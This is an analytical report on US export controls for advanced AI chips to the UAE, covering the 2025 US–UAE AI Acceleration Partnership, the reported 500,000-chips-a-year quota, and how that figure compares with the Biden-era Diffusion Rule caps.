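# The US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and the reported 500,000 AI chips a year

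## How US licensing of AI chips for the UAE worked before the deal

In May 2025 Bloomberg and Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the United States might let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. The number has circulated ever since, but it is unclear whether anyone agreed to it, either in the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership (the Partnership), which the two governments announced that month, or later.

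US law required an export licence to send chips of that class to the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issues these licences, each of which permits a particular export to a named recipient. BIS takes its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations sort goods by technical description and countries into lettered groups, and whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on its destination, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Officials decide each exporter's application under a review policy that BIS has published in advance, which sets a "presumption of approval" for some destinations and a "presumption of denial" for others.

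Each licence therefore covers a particular transaction. The US government did not have to decide how many AI chips the UAE could have in total until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration introduced country caps in its Diffusion Rule.

### From China in 2022 to the UAE in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting AI chips on 7 October 2022, with controls aimed at China. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of favoured partners. Group D:1 is for national security concerns, D:4 for missile proliferation, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in D:4. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a legal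 summary of the rule, gives the UAE as the example of a country within the new scope.

The UAE was in D:4 for reasons unrelated to AI. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule that later removed the country from the list, describes the older restrictions as covering rockets, drones and other missile-related goods. BIS used this existing list for its chip controls because it wanted to close routes to China through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC".

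BIS had in mind two ways Chinese companies could use controlled chips through other countries. One is diversion, in which someone ships a chip to a permitted country and then on to China. The other is remote access, in which the chip stays in a data centre in, say, Abu Dhabi, and a Chinese company uses it over the internet. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and running data centres abroad. A licence requirement on hardware addresses diversion fairly directly but does less about remote access, because the rented chip never crosses another border. On remote access, BIS only asked cloud providers and others in the 2023 rule to comment on possible regulations, such as a duty to check who their customers are.

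That left much to the conditions on individual licences. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that these conditions should stop Chinese customers from training advanced models on exported chips. They did not want to cut those customers off from foreign cloud services entirely, because they saw some advantage to the United States in keeping them dependent. They also doubted that limits on small shipments would achieve much, because so many people can already rent time on clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

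On paper, the 2023 policy towards the UAE was lenient. BIS presumed approval of licence applications for countries outside Macau and Country Group D:5, which covers arms-embargoed countries. If the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, BIS presumed denial. Many less powerful data-centre chips could go to the UAE under a licence exception, without advance notice to BIS. In practice, the government seems to have let through fewer chips than the rule's wording suggests. Microsoft, in a November 2025 statement on its Emirati investments, called itself "one of the few companies" to have secured licences for the UAE under Biden, and credited this largely to its work on the security conditions.

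### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

Much of the American hesitation concerned G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm with a cloud business called Core42. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) lists the Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as a minority shareholder. Microsoft is another, through a $1.5 billion investment announced in April 2024. That investment brought Microsoft's Brad Smith onto the G42 board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

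Adamson reports that G42 plans tens of gigawatts of data centres around the world. Each gigawatt takes hundreds of thousands of chips that, for now, only the United States can provide. Sheikh Tahnoon was both a senior UAE official and the chairman of G42 when he went to Washington in March 2025, partly to press for easier access to Nvidia's products.

Washington's objection was China, and in particular Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) report in Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that G42 agreed under Biden to divest from Huawei to clear the way for its partnership with Microsoft. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the administration "begrudgingly" let Microsoft take advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, on security terms that included G42 cutting its ties with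 Chinese technology firms and engineers. Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers physical and cyber security, export controls and checks on customers.

Adamson cites reports that G42, to keep its promise, sold its holdings in all Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware from its data centres. She also cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that the Chinese holdings had quietly gone to Lunate, a new investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. If that is right, the company met the condition but Sheikh Tahnoon kept control of the assets. Hawkins and colleagues report that some Pentagon officials doubted G42 would ever fully separate itself from China. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House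 committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any further agreement. The UAE repeatedly gave assurances that it would keep to the terms. None of this shows that any chip went from G42 to China. Officials disagreed about how far to trust the company, so they could reach opposite conclusions about the same application.

### What Biden-era licences had let in

The best figure for the period comes from a company that held the licences. Microsoft states that those it obtained under Biden allowed it to build up in the UAE "the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs", using a mixture of A100, H100 and H200 chips. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work.)

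This figure covers only Microsoft, and a few other companies also had licences. Microsoft does not say when the chips arrived, so the figure is a better guide to what the Biden-era licences permitted than to how many chips were in Emirati data centres on a given day in early 2025.

Fortune (2025) misread the figure as more than 21,000 Nvidia processors, but it counts A100 equivalents. An H100 or H200 does the work of several A100s, so the number of physical chips must have been smaller than 21,500, possibly much smaller. Mistakes like this are common in discussions of chip exports and can change a total severalfold.

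### How to count chips

Nvidia's A100 AI chip first shipped in 2020. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, began shipping in late 2022, and the Blackwell generation in late 2024. Blackwell made up most of Nvidia's AI chip revenue by mid-2025, according to *Methodology*, the notes to a chip sales database from the research group Epoch AI. Buyers mostly get Blackwell chips inside systems called GB200 and, since mid-2025, GB300. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected the next generation, Rubin, in late 2026.

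US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. If the chip can handle several number formats, the highest result counts. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8 × 1,979, or 15,832. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into that category if its performance relative to its area is high enough. BIS added this second test to stop buyers from assembling the same power from a larger number of small chips.

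Analysts more often use the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The specifications that IFP gives lead to these values:

| Chip | Generation | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100-equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
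| H100 or H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 1.0 | 15,832 |
| GB200, per GPU | Blackwell | 5,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| GB300, per GPU | Blackwell | 5,000 | 2.5 | 60,000 |

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also count each GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, a shipment of 100,000 GB200s equals 250,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a little under a third of the H100's rate, so Microsoft's Biden-era total of 21,500 A100s equals roughly 6,800 H100-equivalents.

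The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200, but its TPP is 50% higher because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic (15,000 trillion operations a second against 10,000) and TPP is based on whichever number format gives the highest score. IFP warns that TPP can mislead across chip generations for this reason. Its industry contacts said that, as of December 2025, AI companies were not yet using Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train models. H100-equivalents avoid this problem, but they are also based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for real performance.

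A more basic difficulty is that "a chip" can mean different things. A GB200 system has two Blackwell GPUs for every central processor, and people in the industry call the set of three a superchip. Each Blackwell GPU consists of two silicon dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once referred to six million Blackwell GPUs, but Epoch AI points out that he was counting dies and that the company had shipped three million GPUs. So "100,000 GB200s" is 250,000 H100-equivalents if the unit is GPUs, 500,000 if it is superchips, and 125,000 if it is dies. The table counts GPUs, which is the usual practice. If a press report gives only a number of chips, readers can't tell which unit was counted.

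### Quotas in chips and quotas in TPP

The unit matters even more for a limit that runs over several years. A quota counted in chips limits how many a country receives but not how powerful each one is, so the total computing power can rise as chips improve. Suppose the limit is 100,000 chips a year. A buyer who fills it with H200s gets 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one who fills the same limit with GB200s a year or two later gets 250,000. Rubin chips would raise the total again, to the extent that they outperform Blackwell.

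If the limit is set in TPP instead, at the level of those 100,000 H200s, it is about 1.58 billion. The buyer may then have 100,000 H200s, about 39,600 GB200s, or about 26,400 GB300s. Chips with higher TPP use up the allowance faster, so the total TPP allowed stays the same until someone amends the rule. But a TPP limit does not reflect other improvements. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 40% more memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running trained models.

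The reported quota was a number of "the most advanced" chips, while the Diffusion Rule set its country caps in TPP, so comparing the two requires choosing a chip and a year. BIS has less need to guess because licence applications for AI chip exports must state the shipment's total TPP, added up chip by chip, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026.

### Timeline, January 2025 to July 2026

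The Federal Register and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note, supply most of the regulatory dates.

- **15 January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Diffusion Rule.
- **21 March 2025:** The White House announces a UAE pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
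- **13 May 2025:** Bloomberg publishes its account of the reported quota.
- **May 2025:** The US and UAE governments announce the Partnership.
- **September 2025:** The Commerce Department approves new licences for Microsoft in the UAE.
- **3 November 2025:** Microsoft discloses those licences.
- **November 2025:** The Commerce Department authorises chip exports to G42.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS issues guidance on chip exports to companies with parents in arms-embargoed countries.
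- **10 July 2026:** BIS's new rule for the UAE takes effect.
- **14 July 2026:** BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, tells Congress that the administration no longer intends to replace the Diffusion Rule.

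## What was reported and what was announced in May 2025

The 500,000 figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters around the time of President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The two governments published accounts of the Partnership on the day of the visit and over the next two weeks. None of these gives a number of chips, though they confirm some of the other terms the sources described.

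### The press reports

The New York Times published first, on 12 May. Its article, which Visit in Rajasthan reposted as *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*, described talks led on the American side by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. Some of the chips would go to a partnership between G42 and OpenAI, and others directly to G42. One source said the deal was not yet final.

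The next day, Hawkins and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that the administration was weighing a deal that would give the UAE access to 500,000 top-end chips a year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centres in the country, possibly including OpenAI. The sources stressed that the two sides were still negotiating and that the terms could change. They did not know what national security conditions US officials would attach.

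Reuters followed with the fullest account, Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, which cited two sources for a "preliminary agreement" on 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. The agreement would last at least through 2027 and might run to 2030. G42 would get 20% of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and US companies with large AI operations, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would share the rest. G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE.

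Freifeld's sources also made clear that the draft could change. One described growing opposition inside the US government over the previous day. A source also said that a working group, which did not yet exist, would define an advanced AI chip and set the security requirements. The negotiators had therefore drafted a number before defining which chips it covered, though a source said it referred to the most advanced GPUs, which at the time could have meant Blackwell or the forthcoming Rubin. In the copy of the report that Malay Mail ran on 15 May, the Commerce Department had no comment, Nvidia declined to comment, and the White House, G42 and the UAE had not immediately responded.

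The reported quota would total 1.5 million chips from 2025 through 2027, or 3 million through 2030. G42's share would be 300,000 chips by the end of 2027, or 600,000 by the end of 2030. The different totals are probably why Bloomberg's headline had "over a million" chips and Freifeld's had "millions" for what seems to be the same draft.

Bloomberg's sources also put G42's share at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of the deal, which is hard to reconcile with the chip count. Spread over 300,000 chips, that is 3.3 to 5 H100s per chip, but a Blackwell GPU is equivalent to only about 2.5. The sources may have expected G42 to buy many Rubin chips, counted superchips with two GPUs each, or assumed the deal would run past 2027. Any of these would explain the difference, but each implies a different amount of computing power for the full 500,000 chips.

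The best evidence that a chip deal was still in place on the day of the visit is a later New York Times article, which appeared in the Oman Observer as *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* (2025). Three people familiar with the talks told the Times that the two countries had reached a deal for "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Shipments would begin in 2025, with about 100,000 chips going to G42 and the vast majority to US cloud companies. The Times did not give the total as 500,000. It said the administration had not disclosed details of the chips, that the details might still change, and that G42 would apparently still need licences.

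Nine current and former US officials told the Times for the same article that they were worried about the deal, either because the protections against China were too weak or because the world's largest data centres could end up in the Middle East by the end of the decade. Some officials accused Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, of negotiating details that others in the administration did not support. One source said that Sheikh Tahnoon had already proposed a similar 5-gigawatt (GW) cluster in 2024, and that Biden officials had turned it down.

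### The official statements

The main joint text, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long and announces that the two governments "have agreed to establish" the Partnership. The United States will help launch a 1 GW AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5 GW cluster, "while meeting robust US security standards". The governments will also work to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. Within 30 days they will set up a working group to implement these commitments and monitor progress. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), dated 16 May, has the same wording.

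Commerce said in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that G42 will build the 10-square-mile campus and operate it with several US companies. The department described the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", with checks on who the customers are. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that American companies would operate the data centres and said the agreement contained "strong security guarantees" against diversion. He also mentioned "major investment in advanced semiconductors" in both countries, the release's closest reference to chip sales.

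It is unclear how G42's reported fifth fits with this, because the official wording allows a share for G42 but does not guarantee one. A few days later Lutnick wrote on X that the government would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE only if they worked with approved operators. The National (2025) quotes his examples: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. G42 is not among them, but these were only examples, and "approved cloud service providers" could easily include G42's Core42.

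The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a fact sheet dated 15 May, that the two countries had "signed an AI agreement" that day. Under it, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, including protections against the diversion of American technology. The fact sheet states that Etihad Airways will buy 28 Boeing aircraft for $14.5 billion and that Emirates Global Aluminium will develop a $4 billion smelter in Oklahoma, but it gives no quantity or price for AI chips.

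The reported and official versions of the matching requirement differ. Freifeld's sources tied it to facilities that G42 built. The Times's sources described financial support for a US data centre to offset each one built for a US company in the Middle East. The White House's version covers all data centres in the UAE and matches them by size and power, not one for one. All three may describe the same clause at different stages of drafting.

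In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, dated 28 May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled US technology (Al Otaiba, 2025). They would have to follow physical and cyber security protocols, with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. He expected 200 megawatts of the campus in 2026. Another version of the statement, with the same date, presents the 1 GW first phase, called Stargate UAE, as the initial project, rather than the whole 5 GW campus.

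In its report on the signing, republished by KSL as *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, Reuters pointed out that the White House and Commerce statements "made no mention" of greater access to advanced chips. It still attributed the 500,000 figure to sources, and wrote that the UAE "could be allowed" to import that many.

Neither government seems to have published a fuller text since. When BIS changed its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it referred to a "technology cooperation deal" and an AI "Cooperation framework", both from May 2025. The Federal Register version of the rule gives web addresses for the export-control guidance BIS relied on but none for the framework, and the rule contains no annual quota. The various official names may not all refer to one document. A signed text may exist somewhere less visible, such as the State Department's records of international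 agreements, and the governments may have put chip numbers in a part they kept private.

### The terms compared

| Term | Unnamed sources | Official statements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 500,000 of the most advanced a year, from 2025 | Nothing | Reported |
| Duration | At least through 2027, perhaps to 2030 | Nothing | Reported |
| G42's share | A fifth, or 100,000 a year | Nothing; G42 builds the campus | Reported |
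| Role of US companies | The remaining four-fifths of the chips | US companies operate the data centres; no shares of chips | Both, in part |
| Matching US data centres | A similar US facility for each one G42 builds | US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | Both, in different terms |
| Security | Requirements left for later | Aligned regulations and protections against diversion | Both; details unsettled |
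| Working group | To define "advanced AI chip" and set security requirements | To implement and monitor the framework, within 30 days | Both, with different tasks |
| Abu Dhabi campus | A data centre deal with OpenAI under discussion | 1 GW of a planned 5 GW | Announced |
| Emirati investment in the US | Pressure from US officials for more | A more efficient process for UAE funds | Both, in part |

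There may be only one working group, with both sets of tasks, but no official text assigns it to define a chip. In March 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the Partnership had called for an AI working group. The National (2026) reported this ahead of a meeting between Emirati and US officials in Washington that week.

### How far the unnamed sources can be trusted

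The reports are good evidence that officials were discussing a draft with this number in mid-May 2025. Bloomberg and Reuters gave the same annual total and split, and the Times's three sources gave the same share for G42. The sources were also broadly right about the matching investment and the working group, which the governments announced soon afterwards. Someone who had invented the chip number would probably not have known about either.

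The agreement between the outlets is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because they may have spoken to some of the same people. An official who favoured the deal might also have talked to reporters to make it look settled, and an opponent might have done so to alarm Congress with a large number. Readers can't tell what a source's motive was, or whether the source had read the draft or only heard about it.

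Bloomberg and Reuters obtained the 500,000 figure before the signing, from people who warned that it could change. In June, five sources told Reuters that US officials had still not settled the security conditions for exporting the chips or how to enforce the agreement, as reported in The New Arab's *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*. Four of them said there was no clear timeline for finishing the deal. Two expected the United States to ban Chinese technology from the site and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals there. Their accounts don't rule out an understanding about numbers, but they are hard to reconcile with a finished deal that entitled the UAE to 500,000 chips a year.

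Later reports repeating the figure added little. Reuters still described a "preliminary agreement" on 500,000 chips in an October 2025 report carried by The Express Tribune, but it was citing its own reporting from May. Even if both governments had confirmed the number, exporters would still have needed licences from BIS before shipping any chips.

### How later accounts changed the figure

Within a week of the visit, the Congressional Research Service (2025), which prepares briefings for members of Congress, wrote that the two governments had "announced" Emirati plans to buy 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, but they had made no such announcement. The error remained eight months later in the summary of the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). Twelve pages in, the same document correctly states that "one report" indicated the administration was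 weighing whether to permit the purchases, and cites Bloomberg in a footnote. A member of Congress who read only the summary would have mistaken a press report for a government announcement, and a possible import limit for a plan to buy.

KSL's copy of the Reuters report has a similar problem. Reuters wrote that the UAE "could be allowed" to import the chips, but the key points above the article, which KSL produced with the help of large language models, describe a shift in US policy "allowing UAE access to advanced chips from 2025".

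The governments did sign the wider agreement, but some writers also treated the chip quota as part of what was signed. The White House used the word "signed" on 15 May, and Al Otaiba repeated it in a July statement to The National (2025), adding that teams were still working "to get chips moving". After Bloomberg reported a first export licence for Nvidia, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* described "a May agreement" that allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 chips. Its full headline described 500,000 Blackwell GPUs as "coming to the Gulf region", as if the first licence covered them all.

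*Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) made the strongest claim, that G42 had been "given permission to import 500,000 units of Nvidia's H100 chips annually". But the 500,000 chips a year were only a proposal, they were for the whole UAE, and they were not H100s. If G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year were Blackwell GPUs, Powers overstates the number of chips for G42 fivefold but their computing power only twofold, because H100s are less powerful. For the UAE as a whole, 500,000 H100s would have well under half the computing power of 500,000 Blackwell GPUs.

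The confusion about H100s may have started with Bloomberg's original article. Hawkins and colleagues expressed only G42's total over the life of the deal in H100-equivalents, but they also called the H100 "Nvidia's current best offering", although Blackwell had been shipping since late 2024. Readers who also saw "the most advanced chips on the market" could reasonably have concluded that the 500,000 were H100s.

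Other writers were more careful. In May 2025 analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) referred to a deal with G42 that the administration was "reportedly considering". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes 100,000 chips a year as what G42 "had sought in earlier discussions", which treats the number as a request. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* is less careful, saying that the agreement "reportedly allowed" 500,000 chips a year but describing G42's 20% as a share of "the quota", which implies that a quota existed.

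In December 2026, a news story also gave a total of 500,000 chips, but for Israel and Qatar, not the UAE. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), by the Dow Jones reporter Joseph Wilkins, combined 300,000 chips that the United States had approved for Qatar with more than 200,000 that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030.

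## How the reported figure compares with the Diffusion Rule caps

Bloomberg's sources compared the draft deal with the limits in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, and Bajwa, summarizing the story for Reuters, wrote that the proposed imports far exceeded those limits. But the rule had several limits for a country like the UAE, so the reported figures range from about twice to 75 times the limit, depending on which limit and which share of the chips a writer compares.

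### Three routes for chips

The rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but its restrictions varied by destination. Eighteen close allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, faced almost no limits. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. BIS capped the quantity of chips that could go to the many countries in between, including the UAE.

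Ordinary licences counted toward the country allocation. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, gives the allocation as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until its licences for a country reached that total, and would then refuse further applications. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation comes to about 49,900 H100s, which the Biden White House rounded to 50,000. A government could double its allocation by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count toward the allocation.

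A company could get a much larger allowance of its own by becoming a National Validated End User. Companies based almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, including G42, could apply. The allowance rose in steps from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to about 320,000. Each allowance covered one company in one country, and an Emirati company could get one only if the US and UAE governments had an arrangement.

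Universal Validated End User status was open to companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. Each could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that group, and up to 25% in all such countries together. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The number of chips these caps allowed depended on a company's total, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that for the largest companies 7% would probably exceed 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. At that level, each of those companies would own more than 4.5 million H100-equivalents worldwide.

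The company allowances did not count against the country allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of an imaginary company, ABC, whose licences use up the host country's allocation until it becomes a National Validated End User. It then uses its own allowance instead. Chips for Universal Validated End Users did not count against the country's allocation either. So the rule set no single cap on the computing power the UAE could host, and the 50,000 limit applied only to buyers without either status.

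Converted into numbers of chips, the fixed caps were:

| Limit | TPP (millions) | H100s or H200s | GB200 GPUs | GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | 790 | 49,900 | 19,750 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1,580 | 99,800 | 39,500 | 26,300 |
| National allowance, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 39,600 | 26,400 |
| National allowance, 2027 | 5,064 | 319,900 | 126,600 | 84,400 |

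### What became of the rule

Exporters were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule by 15 May 2025, but they never had to. On 13 May, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it had told its officers not to enforce the rule. It promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement. Exports to the UAE still needed licences because, as Just Security points out, the older Biden-era requirements remained.

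The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement. BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Because the caps never blocked a shipment, comparing the reported figure with them shows how it differs from what the Biden administration had planned.

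### G42's share and the National allowance

For a large Emirati company, the relevant limit was the National allowance. G42's reported share was 100,000 chips a year. If these were Blackwell GPUs, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the comparison runs as follows:

| End of year | G42's reported share, total chips | H100-equivalents | National allowance, in H100s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
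| 2026 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 270,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 | 2.3 |

On these figures, the draft would have given G42 a little over twice what the Diffusion Rule allowed. That assumes BIS would have granted G42 the status, which is doubtful because many officials distrusted its ties to China. Without the status, G42 would have had to share the country allocation with every other ordinary buyer in the UAE. G42's 750,000 H100-equivalents would have been 15 times that allocation, or 7.5 times if the UAE had signed an arrangement to double it.

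Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a copy of the Bloomberg report, gives a higher ratio. Bloomberg's sources put G42's total of 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents at "around four times" what it could have bought under the Diffusion Rule. The article does not identify which limit they meant. It was probably the National allowance, because four times 320,000 is 1.28 million, near the middle of their range. Four times the country allocation would be only 200,000, and I can't see another limit in the rule that fits.

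A term running past 2027 is one possible reason that range is so far above 750,000, and it fits the figures well. At the same yearly rate, G42 would reach 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 and 1.5 million at the end of 2030, the later of the end dates that Freifeld's sources gave. In that case, "around four times" would be a comparison of up to six years of purchases with an allowance that BIS had set only through 2027.

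The sources may also have converted the chips by TPP, the unit BIS uses. A GB300 has about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, so 300,000 GB300s equal 1.14 million H100s, about 3.6 times the National allowance, without assuming a longer term. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply quite different amounts of useful computing power by the end of 2027.

### The chips for US companies

The other 400,000 chips a year would have gone to US companies. A US cloud company with Universal status would not have needed any of the country allocation, so it is misleading to compare that allocation with the combined total for G42 and US companies. The combined total is 1.5 million chips over three years, or 3.75 million H100-equivalents, which is 75 times the allocation.

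Still, the rule would probably not have allowed all of these chips. The US companies' share comes to 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If each company could place only 7% of its chips in the UAE, the companies would have needed about 43 million worldwide to reach that number. BIS also let US companies apply for National status, but with a cap of 320,000 each, ten companies would have needed that status to reach 3 million. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected the rule to allow "many hundreds of thousands of chips" into the Gulf, split between several companies. Bajwa's "far exceeds" is therefore probably right for the quota as a whole, but calculating an exact ratio would require knowing each company's status and how many chips it owned.

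The rule would also have restricted who ran the data centres. A company with Universal status could let another company operate its chips only if the operator had Universal status too, and G42, as an Emirati company, could not get it. Under the official plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, G42 operates the site together with US companies. They might have had to divide the work differently under the rule.

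### Differences other than size

The Diffusion Rule offered dozens of countries the same terms, while the Partnership is a deal with one government, so the US could ask for something in return, such as investment in US data centres. But the rule also relied on bilateral arrangements to double a country's allocation and to let local companies obtain National status. In principle, the two governments could have negotiated such an arrangement and kept the rule.

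The units differ as well. The Diffusion Rule's fixed caps were in TPP and the reported quota was in chips, so only the quota would have grown in computing power as chips improved.

The rule's security conditions were public and detailed. According to AGORA's copy, a company with either status had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain and account for its own chips at each facility twice a year. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Companies with National status also had to give BIS lists of their current customers. Neither kind of company could train the most advanced closed-weight AI models (those whose developers do not release the parameters) in a country like the UAE without permission from BIS, but both could run them there for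 customers.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* listed what the public did not know about the bilateral deal: who could use the data centres remotely, what say the US government would have over the chips' use, and how it could punish violations. Some of this was still unclear months later. When Commerce authorised chips for G42 in November 2025, it referred to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them. Outsiders cannot check whether those requirements are stricter than the Diffusion Rule's or much weaker.

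### Frontier-scale clusters in the Gulf

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed rough thresholds for judging the Gulf deals, assuming the main aim was to keep the development of the most advanced AI in the United States. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk, though still enough for nuclear weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis. With more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years, Saudi or Emirati companies would be on track to build data centres comparable to those of the leading AI developers. A single company that received more than a million by 2027 could have enough for the world's largest AI training cluster. The largest AI data centre at the time, built by xAI, reportedly had about 200,000 H100s.

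If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, G42 would have had 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, above the 400,000 threshold, and 750,000 by the end of 2027, below the one-million threshold. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy placed the G42 deal above a million, in line with Bloomberg's total. If that total covered purchases up to 2030, their most serious warning does not fit the draft. The thresholds also go out of date quickly. xAI was already planning to install as many as a million GB200s at its site, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected 320,000 H100-equivalents to be about a year behind the frontier by 2027.

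They worried less about chips divided among several companies, because they thought a state would find it difficult to nationalise separate data centres and combine them to build one huge model. That might be easier on a single campus. According to Just Security, the planned 5 GW site could eventually hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia Blackwell B200 chips, or five years of the reported quota. The fear of a single national project would be greatest if G42 owned the whole cluster and US companies only rented their parts.

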